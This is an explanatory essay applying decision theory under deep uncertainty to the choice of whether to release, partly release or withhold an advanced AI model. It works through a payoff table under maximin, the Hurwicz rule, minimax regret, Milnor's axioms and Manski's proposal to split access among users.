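# Decision rules for AI release when catastrophe probabilities cannot be estimated

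## The release decision and the missing probability

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing between options when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. The most familiar rule is to weight each possible result by its probability and pick the option with the best average. This works for an insurer with a century of fire records, but badly under deep uncertainty, when people can describe the possible outcomes and yet cannot credibly estimate, or cannot agree on, how likely each one is. Since the 1930s, economists, statisticians, philosophers and engineers have proposed other rules for such cases, and they still disagree about which one a sensible person should follow.

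The release of an advanced AI model is a case of this kind. A developer that has finished training a model must decide whether to keep it in-house or release it, which means making it available outside the developer, to everyone or to selected users. The developer has added safeguards to stop the model from doing things like helping someone build a biological weapon. If the safeguards fail, the result may be a catastrophe that no later decision can reverse. Switching off the service would not undo an epidemic, and the developer cannot recall copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program) once it has published them. The developer also has limited time to study the question, because rivals are about to release models of their own, customers are waiting, and some people may come to harm because they lack the model. A regulator with the power to block the release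 faces the same choice. Informed people disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

### A table of payoffs

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out the standard way to write down such a choice. The chooser lists the options and the possible states, where a state is one complete way the unknown facts might be. For each pair of option and state, the chooser enters a payoff, a number for how good the result would be. The chooser has to fix the list of states beforehand, so the method covers only possibilities that somebody has thought of.

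Here is a small version of the release decision. The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Costly to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | -1000 | 100 |
| Limited release | 70 | -150 | 60 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | -120 |

In the "safe" state, the safeguards work and nobody is harmed by lacking access to the model. Releasing the model to everyone has a value of 100, the full benefit. Limited release to selected users has a value of 70 because those users get most of the benefit. Holding the model back has a value of 0, the baseline.

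"Unsafe" means the safeguards fail and a wide release leads to catastrophe, so the payoff for wide release is -1000. Limited release also does harm, but fewer people have access and the developer can cut them off sooner, so the loss is 150. Holding the model back gives 0 again, assuming a model kept in-house hurts no one.

"Costly to withhold" is a state in which the model is safe and defenders are harmed by not having it. For example, attackers may be probing hospital networks with other tools. Release gives 100, as in "safe", because everyone gets the model, including the defenders. Limited release gives 60 rather than 70 because a minority of defenders are not among the selected users and take losses. Hold gives -120 because none of the defenders get the model.

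One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Almost everyone who works on decision theory agrees that a chooser should discard dominated options, as Dominitz and Manski note. No option in this table is dominated. Release does best in "safe" and "costly to withhold", followed by Limited release and then Hold, and this ranking is reversed in "unsafe". Each option is best or second best in at least one state, so there is some case for each.

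That result depends on which states are on the list. If a developer feels sure that its safeguards cannot fail and removes the middle column, release dominates both alternatives and the decision looks easy. Dominitz and Manski warn more generally that leaving realistic states off the list makes good options look dominated. Including states that could not really occur has the opposite effect, because it keeps options that the chooser should have dropped. If this model could not really cause a catastrophe, only the middle column would keep release from dominating. Decision theory offers little help in telling a realistic list from an unrealistic one, so people have to argue about that using evidence about the model.

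### Where expected value stalls

When no option is dominant, the usual next step is to calculate each option's expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. If u is the probability of "unsafe", the expected value of release is 100(1 − u) − 1000u, or 100 − 1100u, because release has a payoff of 100 in both other states. The expected values of the other two options also depend on how the remaining probability is divided between "safe" and "costly to withhold". Only to make the calculation possible, this example assumes a 10 percent chance of "costly to withhold", which leaves a probability of 0.9 − u for "safe".

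| Chance of "unsafe" | Release | Limited release | Hold | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 67 | -12 | Release |
| 10% | -10 | 47 | -12 | Limited release |
| 50% | -450 | -41 | -12 | Hold |

The best choice changes from Release to Limited release when u, the chance of catastrophe, reaches about 3.5 percent, and from Limited release to Hold at about 37 percent. At each of these break-even probabilities, the two options have equal expected value. A safety team's report that the chance of catastrophe is "low" therefore doesn't help much, since the word could describe both 2 percent, which favours Release, and 6 percent, which favours Limited release. The arithmetic is simple, but it can't settle the decision because nobody can estimate u to within a few percentage points and defend the figure to someone who doubts it.

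### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The American economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of the missing probability in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, the chooser knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, whereas an uncertain situation is generally too close to unique for such a group to exist. Knight drew the distinction to explain profit. He argued that risk does not prevent perfect planning, so only true uncertainty could account for the profits and losses that remain in a competitive economy.

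Knight sorted probabilities by where they come from. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six because the faces of a die are alike. An insurer cannot calculate the chance that a particular building will burn, but can count fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither. He measures what he can and makes an estimate, but there are too few cases like his to show how often such estimates are wrong. Knight conceded that one can always assemble a class of cases by defining similarity loosely enough. Past AI releases could be treated as such a class, since developers have released a great many models without catastrophe. How reassuring that record is depends on how closely the next model resembles the earlier ones, and people worry about the next model mainly because it can do things they could not.

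Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is less tidy than the version economists usually quote. He thought that a person facing one isolated case turns an opinion into a rough "so many successes in so many trials" and then treats it like any other probability, so the distinction makes no difference to what the person does. It still matters in practice because few decisions are truly isolated, and over a lifetime good and bad judgements partly cancel out. The only exception Knight could imagine was a decision that puts one's whole fortune, or one's life, at stake. A release that might end in catastrophe looks a lot like that exception, since no later successes would make up for the catastrophe. Knight wrote that both the odds and the size of the stakes ought to influence such a choice, but he did not turn this into a rule.

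John Maynard Keynes reached a similar position by way of investment. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article that answered critics of his book on the same subject, set roulette, life expectancy and even the weather on one side, as at most moderately uncertain. On the other side he put the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention. For these, he wrote, there is no scientific basis for any calculable probability: "We simply do not know." (The passage dates from 1937, although some later papers place it in 1921, the year of Knight's book.)

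Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they save face by relying on conventions. They assume that the future will resemble the present more than experience warrants, take existing prices and output to reflect a correct view of the future, and copy everyone else because they distrust their own judgement. A developer follows the same conventions when it decides to release a model because previous models did no great harm, investors seem untroubled, and a rival is releasing too. Keynes thought such conventions flimsy and liable to collapse suddenly because they are not based on knowledge. His criticism applies equally to conventional alarm, so it does not favour Hold over Release.

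Uncertainty in this sense still allows the chooser to list what might happen. Ignorance is worse, because the chooser cannot do even that. Knight touched on it when he included among uncertainties events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement. A table of payoffs has no column for such events. Decision theory's rules for deep uncertainty assume that the columns are there and only the probabilities are missing, and for AI that assumption is open to doubt.

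Uncertainty also comes in degrees. Writers on regulation distinguish bounded uncertainty, where the evidence confines a probability to some range, from pure uncertainty, where the evidence does not narrow it at all. A range of 1.99 to 2 percent is in practice risk, while a range of 1 to 99 percent is close to pure uncertainty. How much a range helps depends on where the break-even probabilities lie. If the chance of "costly to withhold" stays at 10 percent and the evidence puts u between 5 and 30 percent, Limited release has the highest expected value throughout that wide range, so a more precise estimate would not change the decision. A range of 1 to 10 percent is much narrower but leaves the choice open, because the best option changes at 3.5 percent. Regulators often have some range, which is one reason to think that pure uncertainty is rare. The difficult cases are those in which people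 cannot agree on the range either.

### The reply that everyone has a probability

Many economists and statisticians reject this distinction. They think a probability is a feature of a person's choices, so anyone who makes a choice has one.

The argument owes most to the American statistician Leonard Savage, whose main book, *Foundations of Statistics*, first appeared in 1954. Savage (1972) imagines a man holding a brown egg and a white egg, both unbroken, who is offered a dollar if he can name an egg that turns out to be good. If he picks the brown one, then for him the brown egg is more likely to be good than the white. This can be inferred without asking what he feels or having statistics about eggs. Savage derived numerical probabilities from comparisons like this and a handful of postulates about consistency. One postulate rules out circular preferences. Others grew out of what he called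 the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the election, and would also buy it if the Democrats won, should buy it now. The principle is closely related to dominance, and Savage admitted that it settles decisions all too rarely. The historian of economics Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, credits him with making it seem compelling that people should behave as though their beliefs were personal probabilities.

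Milton Friedman, who had worked with Savage in Chicago, concluded that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was invalid, because we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. The passage appears in *Radical Uncertainty*, a text from SUERF, a European association for research on money and finance.

This reply has some force when applied to the table. Suppose a developer accepts the payoffs and the 10 percent for "costly to withhold", but chooses Release while protesting that nobody can know the chance of failure. A follower of Savage will answer that the developer has acted as if that chance were below 3.5 percent, and will ask whether it is willing to say so in public. A regulator who insists on Hold has also taken a view, because it has acted as if the chance were above 37 percent.

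But we can infer a probability from the choice only if the chooser was maximising expected value. Someone who held the model back because the worst case was intolerable, without weighing any odds, would also appear to believe in a chance above 37 percent, though they held no such belief. Savage's postulates are meant to close this gap by showing that a consistent chooser must behave like a maximiser of expected value, so the dispute becomes whether consistency requires all the postulates. Savage acknowledged one weak point and considered letting some pairs of options be incomparable, which would fit the experience of being unable to decide. He guessed that this would prove a blind alley, but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could tell.

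The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made a different objection in 1983. One could surely get a political scientist to put a number on the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but Elster doubted that anyone would even contemplate acting on it. Being able to elicit a number does not make it rational to act on that number. This seems right, and it does not really contradict Savage's framework, because Savage offered his postulates as a way to check his own decisions for consistency. Consistency is a weak requirement, since a developer who puts u at 1 percent and a critic who puts it at 50 percent can both satisfy every postulate and will still make opposite choices. The subjective reply shows that a single chooser can always proceed, but a developer and a regulator who start from different numbers cannot use it to settle which number is nearer the truth.

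Producing a probability anyway also causes problems. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. He attributes the habit to incentives, because scientists are rewarded for strong findings and the public wants unequivocal recommendations. One result is what he calls dueling certitudes, in which experts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions without drawing attention to those assumptions. He recommends reporting the range that credible assumptions allow, then choosing with a decision rule that can use a range.

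### Why not call them equally likely?

The principle of insufficient reason, also called the principle of indifference, is an older solution that doesn't require examining anyone's choices. It treats all states as equally likely when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. With a probability of one third on each state, Limited release has the highest expected value, at (70 − 150 + 60)/3, or about -7, compared with -40 for Hold and about -267 for Release.

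Knight accepted that someone who has to bet on an urn, knowing only that it holds red and black balls, must in practice act as if the chances were even. But he denied that this is like betting on a coin toss. We know that nothing favours heads, but we have no such knowledge about the urn, where the balls may be nearly all red.

A more damaging problem for the release decision is that the best option depends on how the analyst divides up the states. Safeguards can fail because outsiders find prompts that bypass them, or because thieves steal the weights and strip the safeguards out. Suppose an analyst enters these as two states, each with the payoffs of "unsafe". There are now four states with a probability of one quarter each. The expected payoff of Limited release falls to -42.5 and that of Release to -450, so Hold, at -30, becomes the best option, even though no fact about the model has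 changed. A developer who preferred to release could instead split "safe" into 28 states, one for each industry in which the model might prove most useful, and Release would come out ahead of Limited release by about 63 to 62.

To know which division deserves equal weights, an analyst would already need to know something about the probabilities, and the principle was supposed to work without that knowledge. One could reply that some divisions are natural and others are artificial, so the two kinds of failure might really be one state. But the number of names people have for the ways a safeguard can fail isn't evidence of how often safeguards fail.

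Continuous quantities cause the same trouble. The German physiologist Johannes von Kries gave an example in 1886. Suppose we know only that the specific volume of a substance (its volume per unit of mass) lies between 1 and 3. Indifference makes it as likely to be below 2 as above. Density is 1 divided by specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and indifference makes it as likely to be below 2/3 as above. But a density of 2/3 corresponds to a specific volume of 1.5, so the even split now falls at 1.5 instead of 2. An AI developer faces the same problem when choosing whether to apply indifference to the monthly or the yearly chance of failure. If every monthly chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, and the chance stays the same from month to month, the probability of at least one failure in a year is 12/13, or about 92 percent. If every yearly chance is equally likely, that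 probability is 50 percent.

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen considers it settled that logic alone, including any principle of indifference, cannot determine a unique probability. Giving the three columns of the table equal weight assumes that the safeguards have a one in three chance of failing, and nobody has evidence for that figure either.

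## Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret, 1939 to 1954

Between 1939 and 1951, statisticians and economists proposed three rules that need no probabilities, not even equal ones. Each rule uses the table of payoffs to give every option a single score. The rules disagree about the release decision, and the same table shows a flaw in each.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Costly to withhold | Worst | Best |
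|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | -1000 | 100 | -1000 | 100 |
| Limited release | 70 | -150 | 60 | -150 | 70 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | -120 | -120 | 0 |

### Wald's maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald wanted a way to choose between statistical procedures before any data arrive. A procedure is a plan that assigns an action, such as approving or rejecting a drug, to every possible set of data. As Manski explains, Wald judged a procedure in each possible state by its average result over repeated samples. A procedure that does well in one state may do badly in another, so the chooser still has to reduce several averages to one number. In work published between 1939 and 1950, Wald developed the idea of choosing the procedure whose largest average loss across states is smallest.

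Written for payoffs instead of losses, the rule is maximin. If w(c, s) is the payoff of option c in state s, the chooser takes the option with the highest value of

min over s of w(c, s).

The worst payoffs in the table are -1000 for Release, -150 for Limited release and -120 for Hold, so maximin selects Hold.

The rule makes most sense against an opponent. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann had proved his minimax theorem for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a player in such a game should expect the worst because somebody is working to bring it about. A developer is only partly in that position. Attackers do look for the weakest safeguard, but no opponent decides whether the model is capable of causing a catastrophe, or whether hospitals will turn out to need it. For those questions the case for maximin has to rest on caution alone. Mosquera, Borm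 and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, accept this openly. Rational choice, in their terms, means searching for the best action, while cautious choice means trying to avoid disastrous outcomes, and they defend maximin only as cautious. (John Rawls later used the rule in his theory of justice, and John Harsanyi attacked him for it.)

Maximin also needs very little information, because only the order of the payoffs matters. Two people can disagree about whether to score a catastrophe at -1,000 or -1,000,000 and still agree on Hold. The drawback is that maximin ignores nearly everything in the table except the worst payoffs. The choice between Limited release and Hold depends on whether -120 is better than -150, and it would stay the same if Limited release had a payoff of 10,000 in both of the other states.

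Wald's theory lets the chooser randomise, which can improve the worst case. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coin-matching game. A player who must commit to one side can lose the full stake, but a player who tosses a coin against an opponent who cannot randomise has an expected result of zero. In the release table, a lottery that gives Limited release a chance of 4 in 11 and Hold a chance of 7 in 11 has an expected payoff of about -55 in both "unsafe" and "costly to withhold", whereas Hold alone guarantees only -120. But the lottery's payoff is an average over many draws. Once the developer has drawn, it is committed to one option and could lose 150 under Limited release or 120 under Hold. A regulator would also struggle to explain to the public why it had drawn lots.

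### Hurwicz's weighted average

The Polish-American economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for work on mechanism design, proposed a less gloomy rule in February 1951. It appeared in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an American centre for mathematical economics. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, describes his motive. Hurwicz had in mind cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities, and he thought that such cases fell outside Savage's theory of expected utility. His rule scores each option by

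α × (worst payoff) + (1 − α) × (best payoff),

where α is a pessimism weight between 0 and 1. With α at 1 the rule is maximin, and with α at 0 it looks only at the best case. (Hurwicz himself started from the weight on the best payoff, and many textbooks still attach α to it and call it a coefficient of optimism, so their figures run the other way.)

Release scores 100 − 1100α, Limited release 70 − 220α, and Hold −120α. Release scores highest when α is below about 0.034, Limited release from there to 0.7, and Hold above 0.7. People who disagree widely about how pessimistic to be can therefore still agree on Limited release. But someone has to choose α, and no fact about the model helps with that choice.

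The weight α applies to each option's worst state, which can differ between options, so it can't be the probability that things go wrong. When a chooser with α at 0.7 scores Limited release, the 0.7 falls on "unsafe", where that option does worst. When the same chooser scores Hold, the 0.7 falls on "costly to withhold", and the two states cannot both have a probability of 0.7. Later writers applied the same weight to an option's lowest and highest expected values, which avoids treating a single column as certain.

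### Savage's minimax regret

Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951, three years before he published his own. According to Dominitz and Manski, he objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases and suggested a different way to find an option that does tolerably well everywhere. In each state, take the best payoff that any option offers and subtract the payoff of the option under study. The difference is the option's regret in that state:

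regret of c in s = (highest w(d, s) over all options d) − w(c, s).

The chooser then takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best available payoffs in the three states are 100, 0 and 100, which gives these regrets:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Costly to withhold | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| Limited release | 30 | 150 | 40 | 150 |
| Hold | 100 | 0 | 220 | 220 |

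Minimax regret selects Limited release. "Regret" here means the shortfall from the best payoff possible in the same state of the world, not an emotion.

Hold no longer ranks first under minimax regret because its payoff of -120 in "costly to withhold" is 220 below what Release would have achieved there. Maximin does not count that missed benefit. The two rules differ only in the zero point they use for each state. Adding 100 to every payoff in "unsafe" makes the best available payoff 100 in all three states, and the worst payoffs become -900 for Release, -50 for Limited release and -120 for Hold. Maximin then selects Limited release too.

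TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, recommends Wald's rule to people in charge of health, security or safety, and Savage's to elected politicians who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. An AI regulator arguably fits both descriptions, so the advice does not help it much. But the advice does reflect that Savage's rule is closer to how people judge a regulator after a catastrophe, when they ask what else it could have done rather than whether its decision had the least bad worst case.

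### Changes that ought to make no difference

Suppose the attackers in "costly to withhold" do 40 points more damage than expected, and would do so whether or not anyone had the model. Every payoff in that column falls by 40, to 60 for Release, 20 for Limited release and -160 for Hold. The differences between the options stay the same, so the regrets do not change. But the worst payoff of Hold is now -160, below the -150 of Limited release, so maximin switches to Limited release. The Hurwicz rule can switch in the same way. With α at 0.8, Hold scored -96 and Limited release -106 before the change. Hold now scores -128, while Limited release still scores -106 and becomes the preferred option.

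A defender of maximin can reply that the extra 40 should matter to someone who wants to keep the total loss below some limit, because the size of the loss matters as well as how much of it the chooser could have avoided. This is fair when the numbers measure, say, the cash reserves of a firm close to bankruptcy. It is harder to accept here, because the extra damage gives the developer no new reason to prefer one option to another.

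States that no option can affect cause a more serious problem. If we add a fourth state in which a rival's model causes a catastrophe, with a payoff of -2000 whatever this developer does, all three options have the same worst payoff and maximin ranks them equally. The Hurwicz rule, with any α below 1, ranks them by their best payoffs and selects Release. If wide access to the developer's model would help the relief effort slightly, so that Release has a payoff of -1999 in the new state, maximin selects Release too. That one-point difference decides the choice, regardless of the 1000 points at stake in "unsafe", so a rule known for caution can recommend the riskiest option. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) explicitly requires that states in which all options do equally well not affect the choice. Minimax regret meets this requirement when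 the payoffs are exactly equal, since every option then has zero regret in that state. When Release is one point better, the regrets in the new state are 0 for Release and 1 for the other two, so minimax regret still selects Limited release.

Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding an option can change its choice among the existing ones, even if their payoffs stay the same and the new option isn't chosen. Suppose a fourth option is to hold the model back and also pay for a crash programme of biological defences. It costs 50 if the model is safe. If the model is unsafe, the programme closes a gap that other models would soon have exposed, for a net gain of 100. In "costly to withhold" it relieves a little of the harm but not enough to cover its cost, and the payoff is -130. The best available payoff in "unsafe" rises from 0 to 100, which adds 100 to every other option's regret in that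 state. The largest regrets are now 1100 for Release, 250 for Limited release, 220 for Hold and 230 for the new option, so minimax regret switches from Limited release to Hold.

Someone who takes regret seriously might accept this, because if an achievable option would have gained 100 in "unsafe", Limited release falls further short there than anyone had realised. But the result gives power to whoever draws up the list of options. A lobbyist who wants the model held back could get that outcome without arguing for it, by adding to the agenda a crash programme that nobody will adopt. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule cannot be manipulated this way, because they score each option only on its own payoffs. With any α between 0 and about 0.91, though, the Hurwicz rule would choose the new option, whose best payoff is as high as Release's and whose worst is nearly as good as Hold's.

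### Milnor's axioms

Each rule now had a known flaw, which raised the question of whether a better rule could avoid them all. Milnor (1951) addressed it in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, by listing conditions that a reasonable rule might meet and checking the rules against them. "Nature" in the title means whatever determines the unknown state. Later writers usually cite the version published as a book chapter in 1954.

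| Condition | What it requires | Rules that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The chooser can rank any two options, and the rankings never run in a circle | None |
| Symmetry | The names and order of options and states make no difference | None |
| Strong domination | An option that pays more in every state ranks higher | None |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds along a series of tables does not flip in the table they converge to | None |
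| Linearity | Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all, makes no difference | None |
| Row adjunction | Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others | Minimax regret |
| Column linearity | Adding a number to every payoff in one state makes no difference | Maximin, Hurwicz |
| Column duplication | Entering the same state twice makes no difference | Equal probabilities |
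| Convexity | If two options tie, tossing a fair coin between them is no worse than either | Hurwicz, unless α is 1 |

The example with the 40 points shows a failure of column linearity, and the one with the crash programme shows a failure of row adjunction. The equal-probability rule fails column duplication, because splitting "unsafe" into two identical states moved its choice from Limited release to Hold.

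No rule can meet every condition in the table. In the result Maskin sets out, only the rule that treats all states as equally likely satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity together. The reason is roughly that column linearity makes the choice between two options depend only on the difference between their payoffs in each state, and symmetry makes a ten-point difference count the same in every state. The chooser therefore adds up the differences across states, which is the same as giving each state equal probability. But this sum changes when the analyst enters a state twice, so the rule violates column duplication.

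Milnor also showed which conditions single out the other rules. If the chooser gives up column linearity and insists on column duplication, the remaining conditions apart from convexity lead to the Hurwicz rule for some α. Convexity, which requires that a coin toss between two equally ranked options be no worse than either, then forces α to be 1, which gives maximin. For example, if one option pays 0, 0 and 100 in three states and another pays 0, 100 and 0, the Hurwicz rule gives both a score of 100(1 − α). A coin toss between them has expected payoffs of 0, 50 and 50 and scores only 50(1 − α), which is worse than either option unless α is 1. Minimax regret results from keeping column linearity and column duplication, and weakening row adjunction so that it covers only new options that are not the sole best choice in any state. The crash programme could upset the ranking because it was the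 sole best choice in "unsafe".

These results rely on an unstated assumption that some payoffs could occur in more than one state. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, compare an option that pays 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one with an option that pays 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second, giving up ten points in the good state to gain one in the bad. If every possible payoff in the bad state is lower than every possible payoff in the good state, maximin always ignores the good state. But a rule that ignores the bad state then also meets all the conditions that were supposed to single out maximin, because symmetry, the only condition that links payoffs in different states, does not apply when no payoff could occur in both. With one further independence condition, Puppe and Schlag restore the result for cases where the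 ranges of payoffs overlap. The ranges do not overlap when one of the states is a rival causing a catastrophe, since every option pays around -2000 in that state. Milnor's conditions therefore do not establish that the worst case should decide the choice when a disaster would be far worse than any other outcome.

His table of conditions shifts the dispute from which rule to use to which condition to give up. The TU Delft slides treat row adjunction as the most important condition, column linearity as less important and column duplication as unimportant, and therefore favour equal probabilities. Someone who had just seen an analyst change the recommendation by splitting a state would probably rank the conditions differently.

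### Arrow and Hurwicz on complete ignorance

Hurwicz kept working on the question, and the economist Kenneth Arrow helped him tidy up an inelegant first proof from late 1951. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, the resulting paper, was first published in 1972 (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977). It treats complete ignorance as a state of mind in which nothing singles out any possibility. It does not assume a fixed list of states, since a person who knows nothing has no reason to divide up the possibilities one way rather than another. Column duplication is therefore central to the theory. Arrow and Hurwicz saw their approach as closer to that of the economist G. L. S. Shackle than to theories that derive personal probabilities from consistent choice.

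They proved that under complete ignorance, a choice between options can depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If states 2a and 2b are merged into one, A yields 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, while B yields 1 and 2, so they tie by symmetry. Splitting the second state again doesn't change this. C has the same payoffs as B in a different order, so it ties with B and therefore with A. But A and C differ only in state 2a, where A yields 1 and C yields 2. An option that yielded 1.5 there and otherwise matched them would lie between them, so it would have to tie with both. Payoffs between the best and the worst therefore don't affect the ranking.

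The theorem also allows rules in which α is not fixed. The pessimism weight could, for instance, rise with the size of the possible loss, so that a chooser tolerates mild disappointments but comes close to maximin when facing catastrophes. Many people would find such a rule attractive for AI. The linearity condition excludes it, because under such a rule multiplying all payoffs by ten would change the choice. The result depends little on how one describes the problem. In *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis do without states, assume that the chooser knows only the set of possible consequences of each action, and again find that only the best and worst consequences count.

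This means that all three rules can rank a release option equal to a plainly worse one. In a badly organised version of Limited release, the selected users might include none of the people defending hospitals, so that its payoff in "costly to withhold" is 0 instead of 60. Its payoffs in the other two states are unchanged. Its worst payoff is still -150 and its best is still 70, so maximin and the Hurwicz rule rank the two versions equally. Minimax regret also ranks them equally, because the largest regret of both is 150, although a sensible developer would choose the original.

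The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (2022), turns the same chain of ties into an argument against column duplication. Arrow and Hurwicz required only that an option that is never worse rank at least as high, which allows A and C to tie. Gustafsson requires an option that is never worse and sometimes better to rank strictly higher, so C must beat A, which contradicts the tie. He concludes that every plausible rule must be sensitive to how the analyst divides up the states. This sensitivity therefore cannot be a special objection to equal probabilities, though the economist Ken Binmore had called it fatal to that rule.

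One attempt to repair maximin is leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst payoffs when the worst are equal, then the third-worst, and so on. It ranks the well-organised Limited release higher, and it can still distinguish between options when one state gives them all a payoff of -2000. But it ranks A and B equally when the second state is whole and ranks B higher when that state is split, because B's second-worst payoff is then 2 and A's is 1. Gustafsson lists other repairs and finds that each violates one of his conditions.

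His conclusion depends on those conditions, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that several of them are contested. For a model release, the easiest to doubt is column duplication, which requires that two routes to disaster count for no more than one. A developer who learns that its safeguards can fail through stolen weights as well as through clever prompts has learned something about how likely failure is. It could treat the two routes as one only if it knew nothing about either. Developers seldom know so little, and the Arrow and Hurwicz theorem does not cover partial knowledge. A reader commenting on the M-Phi post suggested more simply that anyone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the outcomes between the best and the worst, and so will never have an adequate rule.

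### Manski's case for minimax regret

The econometrician Charles Manski is the most persistent modern advocate of minimax regret. He defends it by how it helps decision makers and spends little time on axioms. He regards an option's largest regret as a direct measure of the damage done by not knowing the state, which is what a decision maker under deep uncertainty wants to limit.

He also uses it to criticise how medical researchers choose treatments. They commonly run a statistical test that allows a 5 percent chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one and a 10 to 20 percent chance of missing a real improvement. The theory of testing doesn't justify those percentages, and they stay the same whether a mistake would cause a headache or a death. When a planner chooses between two treatments using sample data, regret in any state equals the probability of choosing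 the wrong one multiplied by the resulting loss. Regret therefore treats the two kinds of mistake alike and takes account of their size.

The same arithmetic works for a safety evaluation that decides between Release and Hold. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing and a safe one has a 20 percent chance of failing. If the model is unsafe, regret is 5 percent of 1000, or 50. If it is safe and costly to withhold, regret is 20 percent of 220, or 44. These customary error rates happen to make the two regrets nearly equal, and the larger is a third of the largest regret for Limited release without testing. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, though, the first figure would be 500, and keeping the customary 5 percent would be a serious mistake. The calculation does not require a probability that the model is unsafe, but it does require knowing how often an unsafe model would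 pass, which is difficult to measure without a supply of models that everyone agrees are unsafe.

A decision-maker can also use minimax regret when experts disagree, without averaging their views. Manski and two colleagues applied it to climate policy in 2021. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody can show which model is best, so the three researchers treated each model as a possible state of the world and looked for a policy whose regret would be small whichever model was right. A regulator could do the same with rival accounts of AI risk, provided that each is specific enough to calculate payoffs from. Manski claims only that the resulting choice is reasonable, because he thinks nobody can call one undominated option optimal without pretending to know which state is true.

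### Splitting the population, and splitting access

Manski's most distinctive argument concerns choices that a planner can divide. A health service that does not know which of two treatments is better can give some patients one and some the other. Maximin makes no use of this freedom in his setting and still assigns everyone to the treatment with the higher lower bound. Minimax regret divides the patients. Suppose the average result of treatment A lies somewhere between L_A and U_A and that of treatment B between L_B and U_B. The share of patients who should receive B is

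(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

The first difference is the most the planner could lose by giving everyone A, and the second is the most it could lose by giving everyone B. Each treatment's share therefore grows with the harm that could come from leaving it out. Dividing the patients guarantees some mistakes but keeps them all small, which Manski compares to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. According to *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), the rule assigns everyone to a single treatment only when that treatment dominates.

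Let A be Hold, with payoffs between -120 and 0, and let B be Release, with payoffs between -1000 and 100. The formula gives 220/(220 + 1000), so about 18 percent of users should have access. If benefits and harms both scale with the number of users, the maximum regret is about 180, compared with 220 for withholding the model from everyone and 1000 for releasing it to everyone. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that laws or norms of equal treatment often forbid such splits. The planner must then choose the single treatment with the smaller maximum regret, which here is Hold, and the maximum regret rises from 180 to 220. Developers face fewer restrictions of this kind, since many products reach some customers before others.

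Because of proportional scaling, minimax regret never withholds the model from everybody, however terrible the catastrophe, which may be hard to accept. With a loss of 1,000,000 in "unsafe", it would still give access to about one user in 4,500.

The main difficulty is that the harm from a model may not be proportional to the number of users. Giving a bad drug to a tenth of patients does about a tenth of the damage, because patients' outcomes are mostly independent, but a single person can start an epidemic. Suppose that if the safeguards fail, catastrophe follows whenever at least one user is both able and willing to cause it, and that a full release would reach ten such people on average. Releasing the model to a random tenth of users would reach one on average, and the chance of reaching at least one would be about 63 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent for a full release. With this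 pattern of harm, the share of users that minimises the largest regret drops from 18 percent to about 2.4 percent, and the regret is about 215, barely below the 220 from withholding the model. If any release would let thieves copy the weights, that small gain disappears and Hold is best.

Limited release to carefully selected users has a largest regret of 150 in the table, lower than the 180 of a random split under the most favourable assumption. It keeps 70 percent of the benefit in "safe" but only 15 percent of the harm in "unsafe", because the developer picks the users and can cut them off. A developer staging a release should therefore worry less about how many people have access than about who they are and whether one of them could cause the catastrophe alone.

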